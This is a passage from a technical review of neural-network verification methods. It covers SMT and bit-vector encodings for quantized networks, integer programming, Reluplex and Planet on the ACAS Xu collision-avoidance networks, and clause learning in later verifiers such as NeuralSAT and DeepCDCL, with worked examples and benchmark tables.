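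The 2026 results show that the extra hardness requires both the richer conditions and quantization. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the conditions, and Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to quantization. Robustness is a combination of linear inequalities on a network of fixed width, so the hardness result does not explain why tools for quantized networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones, although Henzinger and colleagues had suggested that it does.

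### Putting knowledge of the network into the encoding

Their practical contribution is a better formula for the same solver. It starts with interval analysis, a simple form of bound propagation. In the neuron with weights 9 and −20, let the first input range from 6 to 14 and the second from 0 to 6. The sum then lies between 9 · 6 − 20 · 6 = −66 and 9 · 14 = 126, or between about −4 and 8 after division by 16. Three simplifications follow:

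- *Fixing what is known in advance.* The value cannot reach 63, so the encoder drops the upper half of the clamp. If the whole interval were negative, it would replace the neuron with the constant 0.
- *Minimal bit widths.* The general rule in the older encoding reserves 14 bits for this sum, but 8 bits are enough for any number from −66 to 126.
- *Removing redundancy.* If one neuron multiplies an input by 3 and another multiplies the same input by 6, the encoder computes 3x once and shifts it by one place. It does the same for equal and opposite weights. Two random 8-bit weights are equal with a probability of about 0.4%, so repeats are common in a wide layer.

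Henzinger and colleagues tested this on 6-bit networks that classify digits and pictures of clothing, letting each pixel change by up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 gray levels. They compared it with the older balanced encoding from 2020. Boolector passes its bit-blasted formulas to a separate SAT solver. The original setup used Lingeling, and the new one used CaDiCaL. They also ran the older encoding with CaDiCaL.

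| | Older encoding, Lingeling | Older encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, solved out of 391 | 63 | 115 | 318 |
| Clothing, solved out of 264 | 2 | 52 | 194 |
| Digits, median time for solved queries | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |

The reported speedup of three orders of magnitude compares the first column with the last, so it includes the effect of changing the SAT solver. When both encodings use CaDiCaL, the ratio of their medians is about 560. These medians cover different sets of queries, because each includes only the queries solved with that encoding, and the new encoding solved many that the old one never finished.

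Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one part at a time on the digit queries.

| Switched off | Solved out of 391 | Total time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Removal of redundancy | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Simplified clamps | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Almost the whole gain comes from simplifying the clamps, which removes a two-way choice. The other two techniques make the formula smaller but add only two or three solved queries. Without the simplified clamps, they solved 88 queries, fewer than the 115 that the older encoding solved with the same SAT solver, so the number of clauses is a poor guide to difficulty here. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that sharing work between products makes variables depend on each other and hampers Boolector's local search, which quickly looks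 for solutions before bit-blasting.

None of this changes the solver. The interval analysis is the kind of reasoning a theory solver for networks would do, but it runs only once, before the search. If the solver later sets a neuron's output to 0, the intervals in the next layer become narrower and more clamps may become unnecessary. The solver can use this only through the weak propagation of the adders' clauses. Henzinger and colleagues suggest integrating the encoding and the solver more closely.

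### When word-level reasoning helps

A lazy bit-vector solver keeps reasoning about whole bit-vectors, or "words", during the search. The solver that Hadarean and colleagues built in 2014 first uses one component to reason about equalities and another to reason about orderings such as a < b. Only if these components cannot decide whether the current literals are consistent does it bit-blast the literals and pass the result to a second SAT solver. Before bit-blasting, it substitutes known equalities and simplifies, which an eager solver can do only before the search.

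On the general benchmark, which came from hardware and software verification, the lazy solver was the only solver in the study to finish six of the problems within five minutes. Boolector, an eager solver, was the only one to finish ten others, so this result doesn't show that lazy solving is stronger overall. Running the eager and lazy solvers in parallel solved the most problems, 42 more than Z3 and 45 more than Boolector. This is probably mainly because the two solvers succeeded on different families of problems, rather than because the parallel version used two processor threads. Taking the better of Boolector's and the lazy solver's results on each problem would have solved 57 more problems than Boolector alone, in a quarter of the time.

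Word-level reasoning helps most when an equality makes a calculation unnecessary. Suppose a program computes x × z and y × z, each only if x = y, and we want to know whether the results can differ. A word-level solver can replace y with x, which makes the two products identical without any reasoning about multiplication. If both products are translated into circuits first, the SAT solver has to prove that two large multipliers agree, which can be very hard.

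A robustness query offers few such shortcuts. It has one copy of the network, the weights are arbitrary constants, and rounding separates each layer from the next. The answer depends on how large the sums can get, but the lazy solver's components for equalities and orderings treat a sum as an unknown quantity. The bit-blasting component would therefore have to handle nearly everything, and the solver would spend extra time going back and forth between two SAT solvers. This is a prediction based on the solver's design, since neither Giacobbe and colleagues nor Henzinger and colleagues set out to compare lazy with eager bit-vector solving on networks. CVC4, which contains both of Hadarean's solvers, ran out of memory on the 6-bit digit network, but Giacobbe and colleagues ran it off the shelf and did not compare its modes.

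Queries with two copies of a network are more promising. In the test for gender bias, the two students differ only in gender, so the sums in the two copies of a first-layer neuron differ only by gender's contribution. One subtraction shows this at the word level, but it is hard to detect once the sums are encoded as two separate adder trees. Bounds on whole numbers are another kind of word-level reasoning, and the experiment with the clamps shows how valuable they are. A lazy solver designed for networks would need bounds more than equalities.

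### Integer programming and other specialized methods

Much of the later work on quantized networks does not use bit-vector formulas. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) recasts verification as minimizing a quadratic function of two-valued variables, the form that special hardware called Ising machines accepts. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can enclose a set of possible values, to study the error that quantization introduces. With a bound on that error, a proof for the real-valued network could also hold for the quantized one if the safety margin is large enough. For one-bit networks, Kim and Luedtke improved integer programming in 2025 by covering all the wrong classes in one problem.

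Integer programming has the clearest record against bit-vector solving for networks of several bits. Zhang and colleagues published the first such encoding in 2022. Each neuron has one 0/1 variable for every value it can output, and four constraints:

- Exactly one of these variables is 1.
- The output y equals the value whose variable is 1.
- The scaled sum z is below the upper end of the range that rounds to this value.
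- The scaled sum z is at or above the lower end of that range.

A 6-bit neuron needs 64 such variables and an 8-bit neuron needs 256, so this encoding grows exponentially with the bit width, whereas circuits grow only quadratically. Interval analysis can reduce the number of variables. For example, the neuron with weights 9 and −20 can output only 0 to 8 on the inputs given above, so it needs only nine. The weighted sum, which takes thousands of clauses in a wide layer, appears directly in the constraints.

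Zhang and colleagues gave these constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi and compared this approach with the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues. Both methods used interval analysis and ran on one thread, with a limit of two hours per query. All the networks were 6-bit and took 784-pixel images as input.

| Hidden neurons and images | Queries | Bit-vector method | Integer programming |
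|---|---|---|---|
| 64, digits | 391 | 315 | 391 |
| 100, digits | 393 | 108 | 366 |
| 64 and 32, digits | 196 | 24 | 122 |
| 64, clothing | 264 | 193 | 263 |

On the queries that the bit-vector method solved, integer programming was about 24 to 3,900 times faster, depending on the network and the size of the change. Both methods had the same networks, inputs and time limits, but they used different encodings and different solvers, so the results do not separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else expressions slow the bit-vector solver, and that Gurobi's search suits these constraints better.

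Integer programming did worse than SAT on fully binarized networks in 2018, probably because its constraints barely restrict a binarized neuron's output when the 0/1 variables can take fractional values. The constraints of Zhang and colleagues are much less affected. For a neuron that cannot reach either end of the clamp, they force y to be within 1/2 of z even with fractional values, so the relaxed problem is almost as tight as the exact one. However, Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic and tolerates tiny constraint violations, so its "unsat" is weaker evidence than an exact bit-vector solver's, even though the encoding is exact.

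The success rates that Henzinger and colleagues report probably apply to a shallower network than their paper describes. The paper gives the network hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues, who used the published network files, list only one hidden layer of 64. Their rerun on that network solved 315 queries, close to the original 318. On a digit network with both layers, the bit-vector method solved only 24 of 196.

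Integer programming also did poorly on the network with the second hidden layer. When each pixel could change by four gray levels, it solved 10 of 49 queries, and the bit-vector method solved none. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended an integer-programming baseline with bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. They report that their method is faster and scales better than earlier ones on image networks quantized with PyTorch.

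## ReLU networks: Reluplex and Planet against general solvers

The weighted sums in a ReLU network are real numbers, so they have to stay with an arithmetic solver. General SMT and integer programming solvers accept such a network without any extension, but they scaled poorly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the tools of the time as limited to very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Two tools from that year, Reluplex and Planet, built knowledge of the ReLU into the lazy architecture in nearly opposite ways. Reluplex delays choosing between phases for as long as it can, while Planet has a SAT solver choose from the start and gives the theory solver better information about the neurons that are still undecided.

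### One disjunction per neuron

Let b be a neuron's weighted sum and f its output. The sum is a linear equation over the previous layer's outputs, and the ReLU becomes a disjunction:

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b < 0 and f = 0).

For the SMT solvers they tested, Katz and colleagues wrote each neuron's ReLU as one if-then-else expression. The encoding is exact and compact because each weight appears once as a number rather than as a circuit of adders.

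If the input condition leaves the phases of n neurons open, there are 2ⁿ combinations, each a separate linear program. At one millisecond per program, 20 open neurons would take about 17 minutes and 40 would take about 35 years. A lazy solver can skip many combinations with one learned clause, but this encoding makes short clauses hard to find. Until the SAT solver picks a side of a neuron's disjunction, no linear constraint connects f to b. The output f can then take almost any value, and so can every sum in the next layer that includes it. The theory solver will usually find no conflict until most of the relevant neurons have a phase. Its explanation then has to include most of them, so the learned clause excludes few combinations. Katz and colleagues report that the exponential growth also occurs in practice, which makes the approach usable only for very small networks.

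### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a candidate value for every variable and uses each equation to express one variable, called basic, in terms of others. When a non-basic variable changes, simplex recomputes the basic ones so that the equations always hold. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex performs a pivot, which swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable in the same equation whose bounds still let it change in the direction needed. If the equation has no such variable, the constraints have no solution.

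Reluplex treats b and f as separate variables and temporarily allows f ≠ max(b, 0). Once every variable is within its bounds, it picks a neuron that violates f = max(b, 0) and repairs it, either by setting f to max(b, 0) or by setting b to f. Either repair can push another variable out of bounds, which ordinary simplex steps then correct. The solver counts the repairs to each neuron and splits only when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. A split creates one case with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0, and the neuron is linear in each. The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a suitable pivoting rule.

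The paper's example network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- b₁ = x and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = −x and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂

The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Katz and colleagues describe the output as always equal to the input, but the equations they list give |x|, which equals x for the inputs in this query.

Each equation also has an auxiliary variable that measures its error and must be 0. This lets simplex treat a violated equation as a variable that is out of bounds. All variables start at 0.

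| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

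The solver returns sat with x = 0.5. The fourth row repairs a ReLU, and the other changes are simplex steps. The solver never splits.

A solver must exclude every candidate before it can answer unsat, and Reluplex relies on bounds to do this. From an equation such as y = f₁ + f₂, it derives an upper bound on y by adding the upper bounds of f₁ and f₂. If a variable has a negative coefficient, it uses that variable's lower bound instead. As with sign functions, a ReLU needs no split once the bounds fix the sign of its input b.

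Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the query is whether y can be at least 1.5. Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ are at most 1 and y is at most 2, which does not rule out 1.5. If the solver splits on the first neuron, the case b₁ ≥ 0 makes x at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0, f₂ is 0, and y is at most 1. By symmetry, y is also at most 1 when b₁ ≤ 0, so the solver returns unsat after one split.

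On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed all the others. Tightening bounds takes time, so Reluplex does it for one variable after each pivot and for all equations only once every few thousand pivots. When the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can jump back over irrelevant splits, as CDCL does.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because one query can take millions of pivots and exact fractions are at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, it measures the accumulated rounding error, and if the error exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds the equations from the original ones. This makes wrong answers less likely but still possible, so an unsat answer from Reluplex or Gurobi is weaker evidence than one from an exact solver.

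### The comparison on ACAS Xu

The networks in the experiments came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The table could be replaced by 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

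Katz and colleagues gave six solvers eight simple queries on two of these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Each query tested whether a certain output could reach a given value, and all eight were satisfiable.

| Solver | Kind | Solved, out of 8 | Time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | none solved |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | none solved |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
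| Gurobi | integer programming | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | simplex with ReLUs | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, it solved these without splitting into cases and timed out on the queries that required splitting.

Reluplex was the only solver to finish all eight queries, but the test was small and favored it. Reluplex repairs a candidate solution until it works, which suits it to finding solutions, and none of the queries required a proof that no solution exists. Such proofs were harder for Reluplex. In the paper's robustness tests on one network, it found counterexamples near one input in 24 to 239 seconds. Near another input, it took 6 seconds to prove that none existed for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

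The main experiment did include proofs, but only for Reluplex. It consisted of ten properties, each on between one and 45 networks.

| Property | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered | Time for answered queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in such cases, "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
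| 3: never "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 hours |
| 4: never "clear" if it is straight ahead and slower | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 to 10: one network each | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

Reluplex answered 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of total running time. The developers judged the behavior in the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable, so they did not repair it. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The single counterexample among properties 5 to 10 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

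Reluplex explored only a small part of the possible search tree. For the third property, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22, although each network has 300 neurons. A full tree of that depth would have about 4 million leaves, but Reluplex made only about 1,240 splits per network.

*Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), a post by a collaborator at Intel Labs, which sponsored the work, argues from these results that ReLUs have to be in the theory solver because handling them at the SAT level would make the problem intractable. The experiment does not establish this, because Reluplex differed from the SMT solvers in its bounds and arithmetic as well as in delaying splits. Planet is also evidence against the claim.

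### Planet: a better picture of undecided neurons

Ehlers published Planet in 2017. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that the tool searches explicitly for an assignment of phases, a choice that Reluplex postpones. A linear approximation of the whole network, including the neurons that have no phase yet, makes this search workable.

For a neuron with b between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the approximation consists of three inequalities:

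- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between its input bounds l and u. Planet first computes l and u by interval arithmetic, then builds a linear program from the triangles and the network's equations. A linear program can also tighten the bounds and shrink the triangles, one layer at a time, by finding the lowest and highest value of each neuron's weighted sum.

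In the small network, x lies between −1 and 1, so the third inequality gives f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ 1, so the linear program rules out y ≥ 1.5 without a split. Reluplex needed a split because it used separate bounds on f₁ and f₂, which don't capture the fact that the two outputs are never large together.

If the query is y ≥ 0.5 on the same inputs, the linear program has solutions that the network does not, such as x = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 0.25. The SAT solver therefore has to choose phases, and each choice replaces a triangle with an exact linear equation. Suppose it first makes both neurons active. Then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x and y are both 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.5. The solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is inactive". When it makes neuron 1 active again, unit propagation makes neuron 2 inactive. The network is then y = x, and x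 = 0.5 is a solution.

A clause with two phases excludes a quarter of all phase combinations, however many other neurons the network has. Planet can find such short clauses because the triangles constrain the undecided neurons, so a contradiction can appear after a few phases are set. It also uses the approximation to infer further phases from the ones already set, much as unit propagation infers literals. With the plain disjunctive encoding, the same SAT solver would have to set many more phases before the arithmetic constraints produced a contradiction.

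*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which neurons to split on first. Planet also lacks a heuristic search for a feasible point, which could end verification early when a counterexample exists. Reluplex is strong at finding feasible points because all its repairs aim at one, but it approximates the undecided neurons more loosely than Planet does.

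### What the general solvers were missing

Katz and colleagues say the SMT solvers did poorly because they have no direct support for ReLUs and use exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic is very unlikely to be the main reason. Reluplex solved seven of the eight queries in less than ten seconds each, so even a solver a thousand times slower would have finished them within the four-hour time limit. Gurobi, which does not use exact arithmetic, also ran out of time on five queries.

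The encoding is a more likely cause, and for Gurobi one can work out how much information it lost. Katz and colleagues described each neuron with a variable d that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. In simplified form, the inequalities that limit f from above are

- f ≤ M·d
- f ≤ b + M·(1 − d)

where M is a very large constant. If d is 1, the second inequality gives f ≤ b, and if d is 0, the first gives f ≤ 0. Gurobi first allows fractional values of d. With b = 0, M = 1,000,000 and d = 0.5, these inequalities allow f to be as large as 500,000. The starting point therefore contains almost no information about the neuron.

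The neuron's own bounds can replace M:

- f ≤ u·d
- f ≤ b − l·(1 − d)

With l = −1, u = 1 and b = 0, f can now be at most 0.5. For any b, the highest f that a fractional d allows is u(b − l)/(u − l), which is the upper edge of Planet's triangle. So the same solver, with the same number of variables, could have started from Planet's approximation if the encoder had computed bounds first. Gurobi can shrink such constants itself when it finds suitable bounds, so the real loss may have been smaller. Still, its failure on every query that required splitting is consistent with a weak starting approximation.

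An encoder could have helped the SMT solvers in a similar way by dropping the disjunction for every neuron whose bounds fix its phase and adding the triangle's inequalities for the rest. Henzinger and colleagues got most of their gain on quantized networks from this kind of preparation, which left the solver unchanged. The encodings that Katz and colleagues list contain no such bounds, while Reluplex tightened bounds throughout its search. The comparison therefore shows that a specialized solver beats general solvers on a plain encoding, but not how the general solvers would have done with a good one.

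Later tools suggest that general solvers do much better when given precomputed bounds, at least for integer programming. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a mode in the successor to Reluplex that first computes bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi. Its developers added the mode because Gurobi and their own search tend to succeed on different problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also uses integer programming with tight precomputed bounds for smaller networks.

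A specialized solver is still useful when bounds are computed in advance, because the best bounds depend on the phases chosen so far. In the small network, the limit on y fell from 2 to 1 after the split, and an encoding written before the search cannot include the tighter limits for every possible split. How much a solver gains by recomputing bounds depends on how many neurons are undecided at the start. There may be few for small changes to an input, but the ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of the input space.

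### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex and kept its central idea of repairing before splitting. Its developers later extended it beyond ReLUs to functions such as the sign functions of binarized networks. In *Marabou 2.0*, the simplex engine no longer adds equations after the search has begun, because each addition meant recomputing the whole system. This change alone cut the engine's running time by more than half.

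The larger change was in how bounds were derived. Reluplex derived them from individual equations of the simplex system, which don't represent layers. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the network's layers from the query, even if the user supplies only the constraints, and then propagates bounds through them. By default it uses linear-expression bounds like those for sign functions, and it can also solve linear or integer programs to tighten the result. The simplex repairs of 2017 were no longer the main selling point by the time of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), in which the Marabou team described its solving strategy as a specialized convex optimization procedure combined with such bounds.

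The simplex core has proved useful for checking answers, which was a weak point of Reluplex. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extends Marabou to justify every bound it derives by storing a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers for the original equations. In the small network, the first two equations are b₁ − x = 0 and b₂ + x = 0. Adding them with multipliers 1 and 1 gives b₁ + b₂ = 0. After a split that sets b₁ ≥ 0, this proves that b₂ ≤ 0. A checker only has to repeat the addition. An unsat proof consists of the tree of splits, with a contradiction proved this way at the end of every branch.

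The researchers tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties on each of the 45 networks. If rounding errors spoil part of a proof, the checker can pass that part to the exact SMT solver cvc5. The researchers suggest a general strategy in which a network verifier computes mostly in floating-point arithmetic and an exact solver handles the small pieces that are numerically difficult. Cvc5's predecessor, CVC4, solved none of the eight queries in 2017, but a solver that is too slow for a whole network can still settle one difficult branch of it.

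### ACAS Xu today

The ACAS Xu properties became a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* tests the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Each query has a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186. All three combine computed bounds with branch and bound, and none is based on Reluplex or Planet. Marabou, which competed on ACAS Xu in 2024, did not take part in 2026.

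PyRAT proved each of the first 28 queries in the published list in 1.1 to 2.1 seconds, excluding startup time. These queries are probably instances of the first property. In 2017 Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of that property and failed to finish four. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which explains part of the difference, but a factor of several thousand is too large for hardware alone. Reluplex was also an early prototype.

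The ACAS Xu networks are also easier to verify than one would expect from their 300 neurons, because they have only five inputs. A verifier can cut the range of one input in half, which tightens the bounds on many neurons at once, and repeat this until the bounds are tight enough to settle the property on each piece. PyRAT uses this strategy on smaller networks. It works far less well on images with thousands of pixels, because halving the range of one pixel changes the bounds very little. Success on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will work on large image classifiers.

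Properties that involve several networks, or several copies of one, are still harder to verify. Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network in one query to try to prove that it gives similar outputs for *any* two similar inputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The 2026 competition added two ACAS Xu benchmarks in a new version of its specification language, which can describe such properties. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties in the first benchmark, which is named for monotonicity. The second, judging by its name, compares networks that should behave alike. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of its queries, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38.

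## Adding clause learning to ReLU verifiers

A plain branch-and-bound search keeps no record of why a subcase failed, so if two subcases fail because of the same two neurons, it repeats the work. Clause learning avoids this by storing the reason. Planet learned clauses over ReLU phases in 2017, and several newer verifiers combine clause learning with faster ways of computing bounds.

### What a clause over phases excludes

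A learned clause records a set of ReLU phases that cannot occur together in any solution of the query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) requires the query to imply the clause, so whether a clause is correct depends on the property as well as the network. In the small example network of Duong and colleagues, the solver learned that x₄ is active. The allowed input (0, 0) makes x₄ inactive, but the clause is still correct because this input does not violate the property and so is not a solution of the query.

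Suppose a solver makes neurons A, B and C active, in that order, and the bounds then rule out a violation. The simplest clause, "A is inactive, or B is inactive, or C is inactive", negates all three choices together. This clause doesn't help a depth-first search, because the search never makes all three neurons active again anyway. It tries C inactive next, and later goes back and tries B inactive.

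If the failure depended only on A and C, the solver can learn "A is inactive, or C is inactive" instead. When it later makes B inactive while A is still active, unit propagation makes C inactive without a call to the theory solver, so the solver skips the half of that branch where C is active.

A clause that repeats 20 decisions excludes only about one in a million phase patterns, all of which the search has just ruled out. Clauses therefore help when the solver can find a few phases that explain the failure, or when the search returns to the same region later, after a restart or in a new query.

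### How NeuralSAT searches

NeuralSAT, the verifier by Duong and colleagues, gives each neuron a Boolean variable for its phase. After each decision and the unit propagation that follows, its theory solver works through four steps:

1. A linear program checks whether the chosen phases are consistent with the query. It leaves out the ReLUs of undecided neurons.
2. The linear solver narrows the range of each input under the chosen phases.
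3. Bound propagation carries these ranges through the whole network, including the undecided neurons. If the output bounds exclude a violation, there is a conflict.
4. If the bounds fix the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, the theory solver propagates that neuron's phase.

In the example network, making x₄ active requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0, whereas the query allowed values down to −2. This raises the lower bound of x₃'s weighted sum, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, from −0.5 to 0.5, so x₃ must be active too. SAT researchers often consider it inefficient to look for every such consequence at every step, but for neural networks this search added only about 4% to the running time on average, because the bounds are already available.

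NeuralSAT chooses the next neuron to split by quickly estimating how much each possible split would tighten the output bounds. After a conflict, it combines clauses and jumps back over irrelevant decisions, as any CDCL solver does.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search. In the experiments, it did so after 300 subcases or 50 seconds, at most three times per query. Each time, it dropped its current decisions, kept the learned clauses, and began again with a different order of splits.

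### What the restart experiment measured

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 robustness queries, all with true properties, for 42 networks that classify small color photographs. They excluded queries that two leading branch-and-bound tools could solve within 20 seconds. With a 30-minute limit, NeuralSAT proved 58 properties with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also reduced the median number of decisions by 9%.

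Every run used clause learning, so the experiment measures the effect of restarts in a solver that learns clauses and does not separate the effect of clause learning from that of fast bounds. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would only amount to rerunning the tool with a different random seed, which they expect to help little. But a new order of splits can help a search that began badly, which is also their stated reason for restarting. Restarting the solver without keeping its learned clauses would show how much of the gain depends on them.

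Results from other tools suggest that clause learning was not essential on these queries. α,β-CROWN proved all 60 properties without it, using the same family of bounds as NeuralSAT. However, its developers had tuned it for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT used one setting for all of them. MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound tool without clause learning, proved 47.

Duong and colleagues also point to the length of the learned clauses. On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 phases and so excluded 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ phase patterns, but that is only one in 65,536 of all patterns. Many of the excluded patterns were probably already impossible, since bounds often fix the phases of many neurons before the search begins.

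### DeepCDCL and the time it takes to shorten a clause

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, look for shorter clauses with elastic filtering, a 1991 method for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs. They took the idea of using it from Planet. When a set of phases fails, the method adds a slack variable to each phase's constraint to measure how far a solution violates it. A linear program then minimizes the total slack, and the method enforces the constraint with the largest slack by setting that slack to 0. It repeats this until no solution remains. The enforced constraints contradict the rest of the query, so their phases form the clause.

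Shortening the clause from each conflict can require solving many linear programs, and Liu and colleagues found that the search spent much of its time waiting for them. DeepCDCL therefore uses ten threads to search, with Z3 handling the clauses and Marabou the network, and another ten to shorten clauses from the most recent conflicts. The search threads add the new clauses as they become available.

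In one query on a digit network, short learned clauses reduced the number of states visited from 179 with Marabou alone to 17 with DeepCDCL. DeepCDCL learned that neuron a could not be active, and that neuron b could not be active while a was inactive, so both had to be inactive. Marabou then derived that a third neuron, c, was also inactive. But another learned clause ruled out a and c both being inactive, which proved the property.

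DeepCDCL and Marabou each ran with 20 threads. On ACAS Xu, with 30 minutes per query, DeepCDCL solved 47 more unsat queries and two more sat queries than Marabou. On digit networks, it solved four more unsat queries but six fewer sat queries. DeepCDCL's threads can get stuck proving that one part of the search space contains no counterexample while a counterexample exists elsewhere.

Besides learning clauses, DeepCDCL differs from Marabou by splitting the input ranges a limited number of times and by simplifying the data structures used for backtracking. Since input splitting works so well on the five inputs of ACAS Xu, it may account for much of the large gain there.

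### Reading a clause off a certificate

A verifier can find a short clause with less computation by reusing the proof that a subcase failed. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the PICID paper, does this with Farkas certificates, the lists of multipliers that Marabou already stores to prove its unsat answers. Each of the network's equations sets an expression equal to 0, so the sum of these expressions, weighted by these multipliers, must also equal 0. If the bounds on the variables force that sum below 0, the subcase has no solution.

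Their example network has two inputs between 1 and 2, three hidden neurons and one output. As before, b is a neuron's weighted sum and f its output.

- x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- 2f₁ + b₂ = 0
- f₁ − b₃ = 0
- f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0

The query is whether y can be −1 or less. It cannot, because y is a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights, but the solver has to derive this. Suppose it has made neurons 2 and 3 inactive. One certificate has the multipliers 0, 0, −1 and −2. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives

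b₃ − f₁ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

The largest value of each term follows from a bound:

| Term | Largest value | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|
| b₃ | 0 | neuron 3 is inactive |
| −f₁ | 0 | a ReLU output is never negative |
| −2f₂ | 0 | a ReLU output is never negative |
| −4f₃ | 0 | a ReLU output is never negative |
| 2y | −2 | the query requires y ≤ −1 |

The left side is at most −2, so it cannot be 0. Only the bound on b₃ comes from a decision, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 3 is active". A clause built from both decisions would be "neuron 2 is active, or neuron 3 is active". The shorter clause excludes half of all phase patterns, while the longer one would exclude only a quarter.

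The multipliers 0, 0, 0 and −1 give an even better certificate. The sum is then −f₂ − 2f₃ + y, which is at most −1. This proof uses no phase, so the clause is empty and the query is immediately unsat. The quality of an explanation therefore depends on which certificate the solver finds.

Under the general rule, a neuron's phase goes into the clause if the certificate uses any bound or equation that the phase introduces. Making a neuron active sets the lower bound of b to 0 and adds the equation f = b. Making it inactive sets the upper bounds of b and f to 0.

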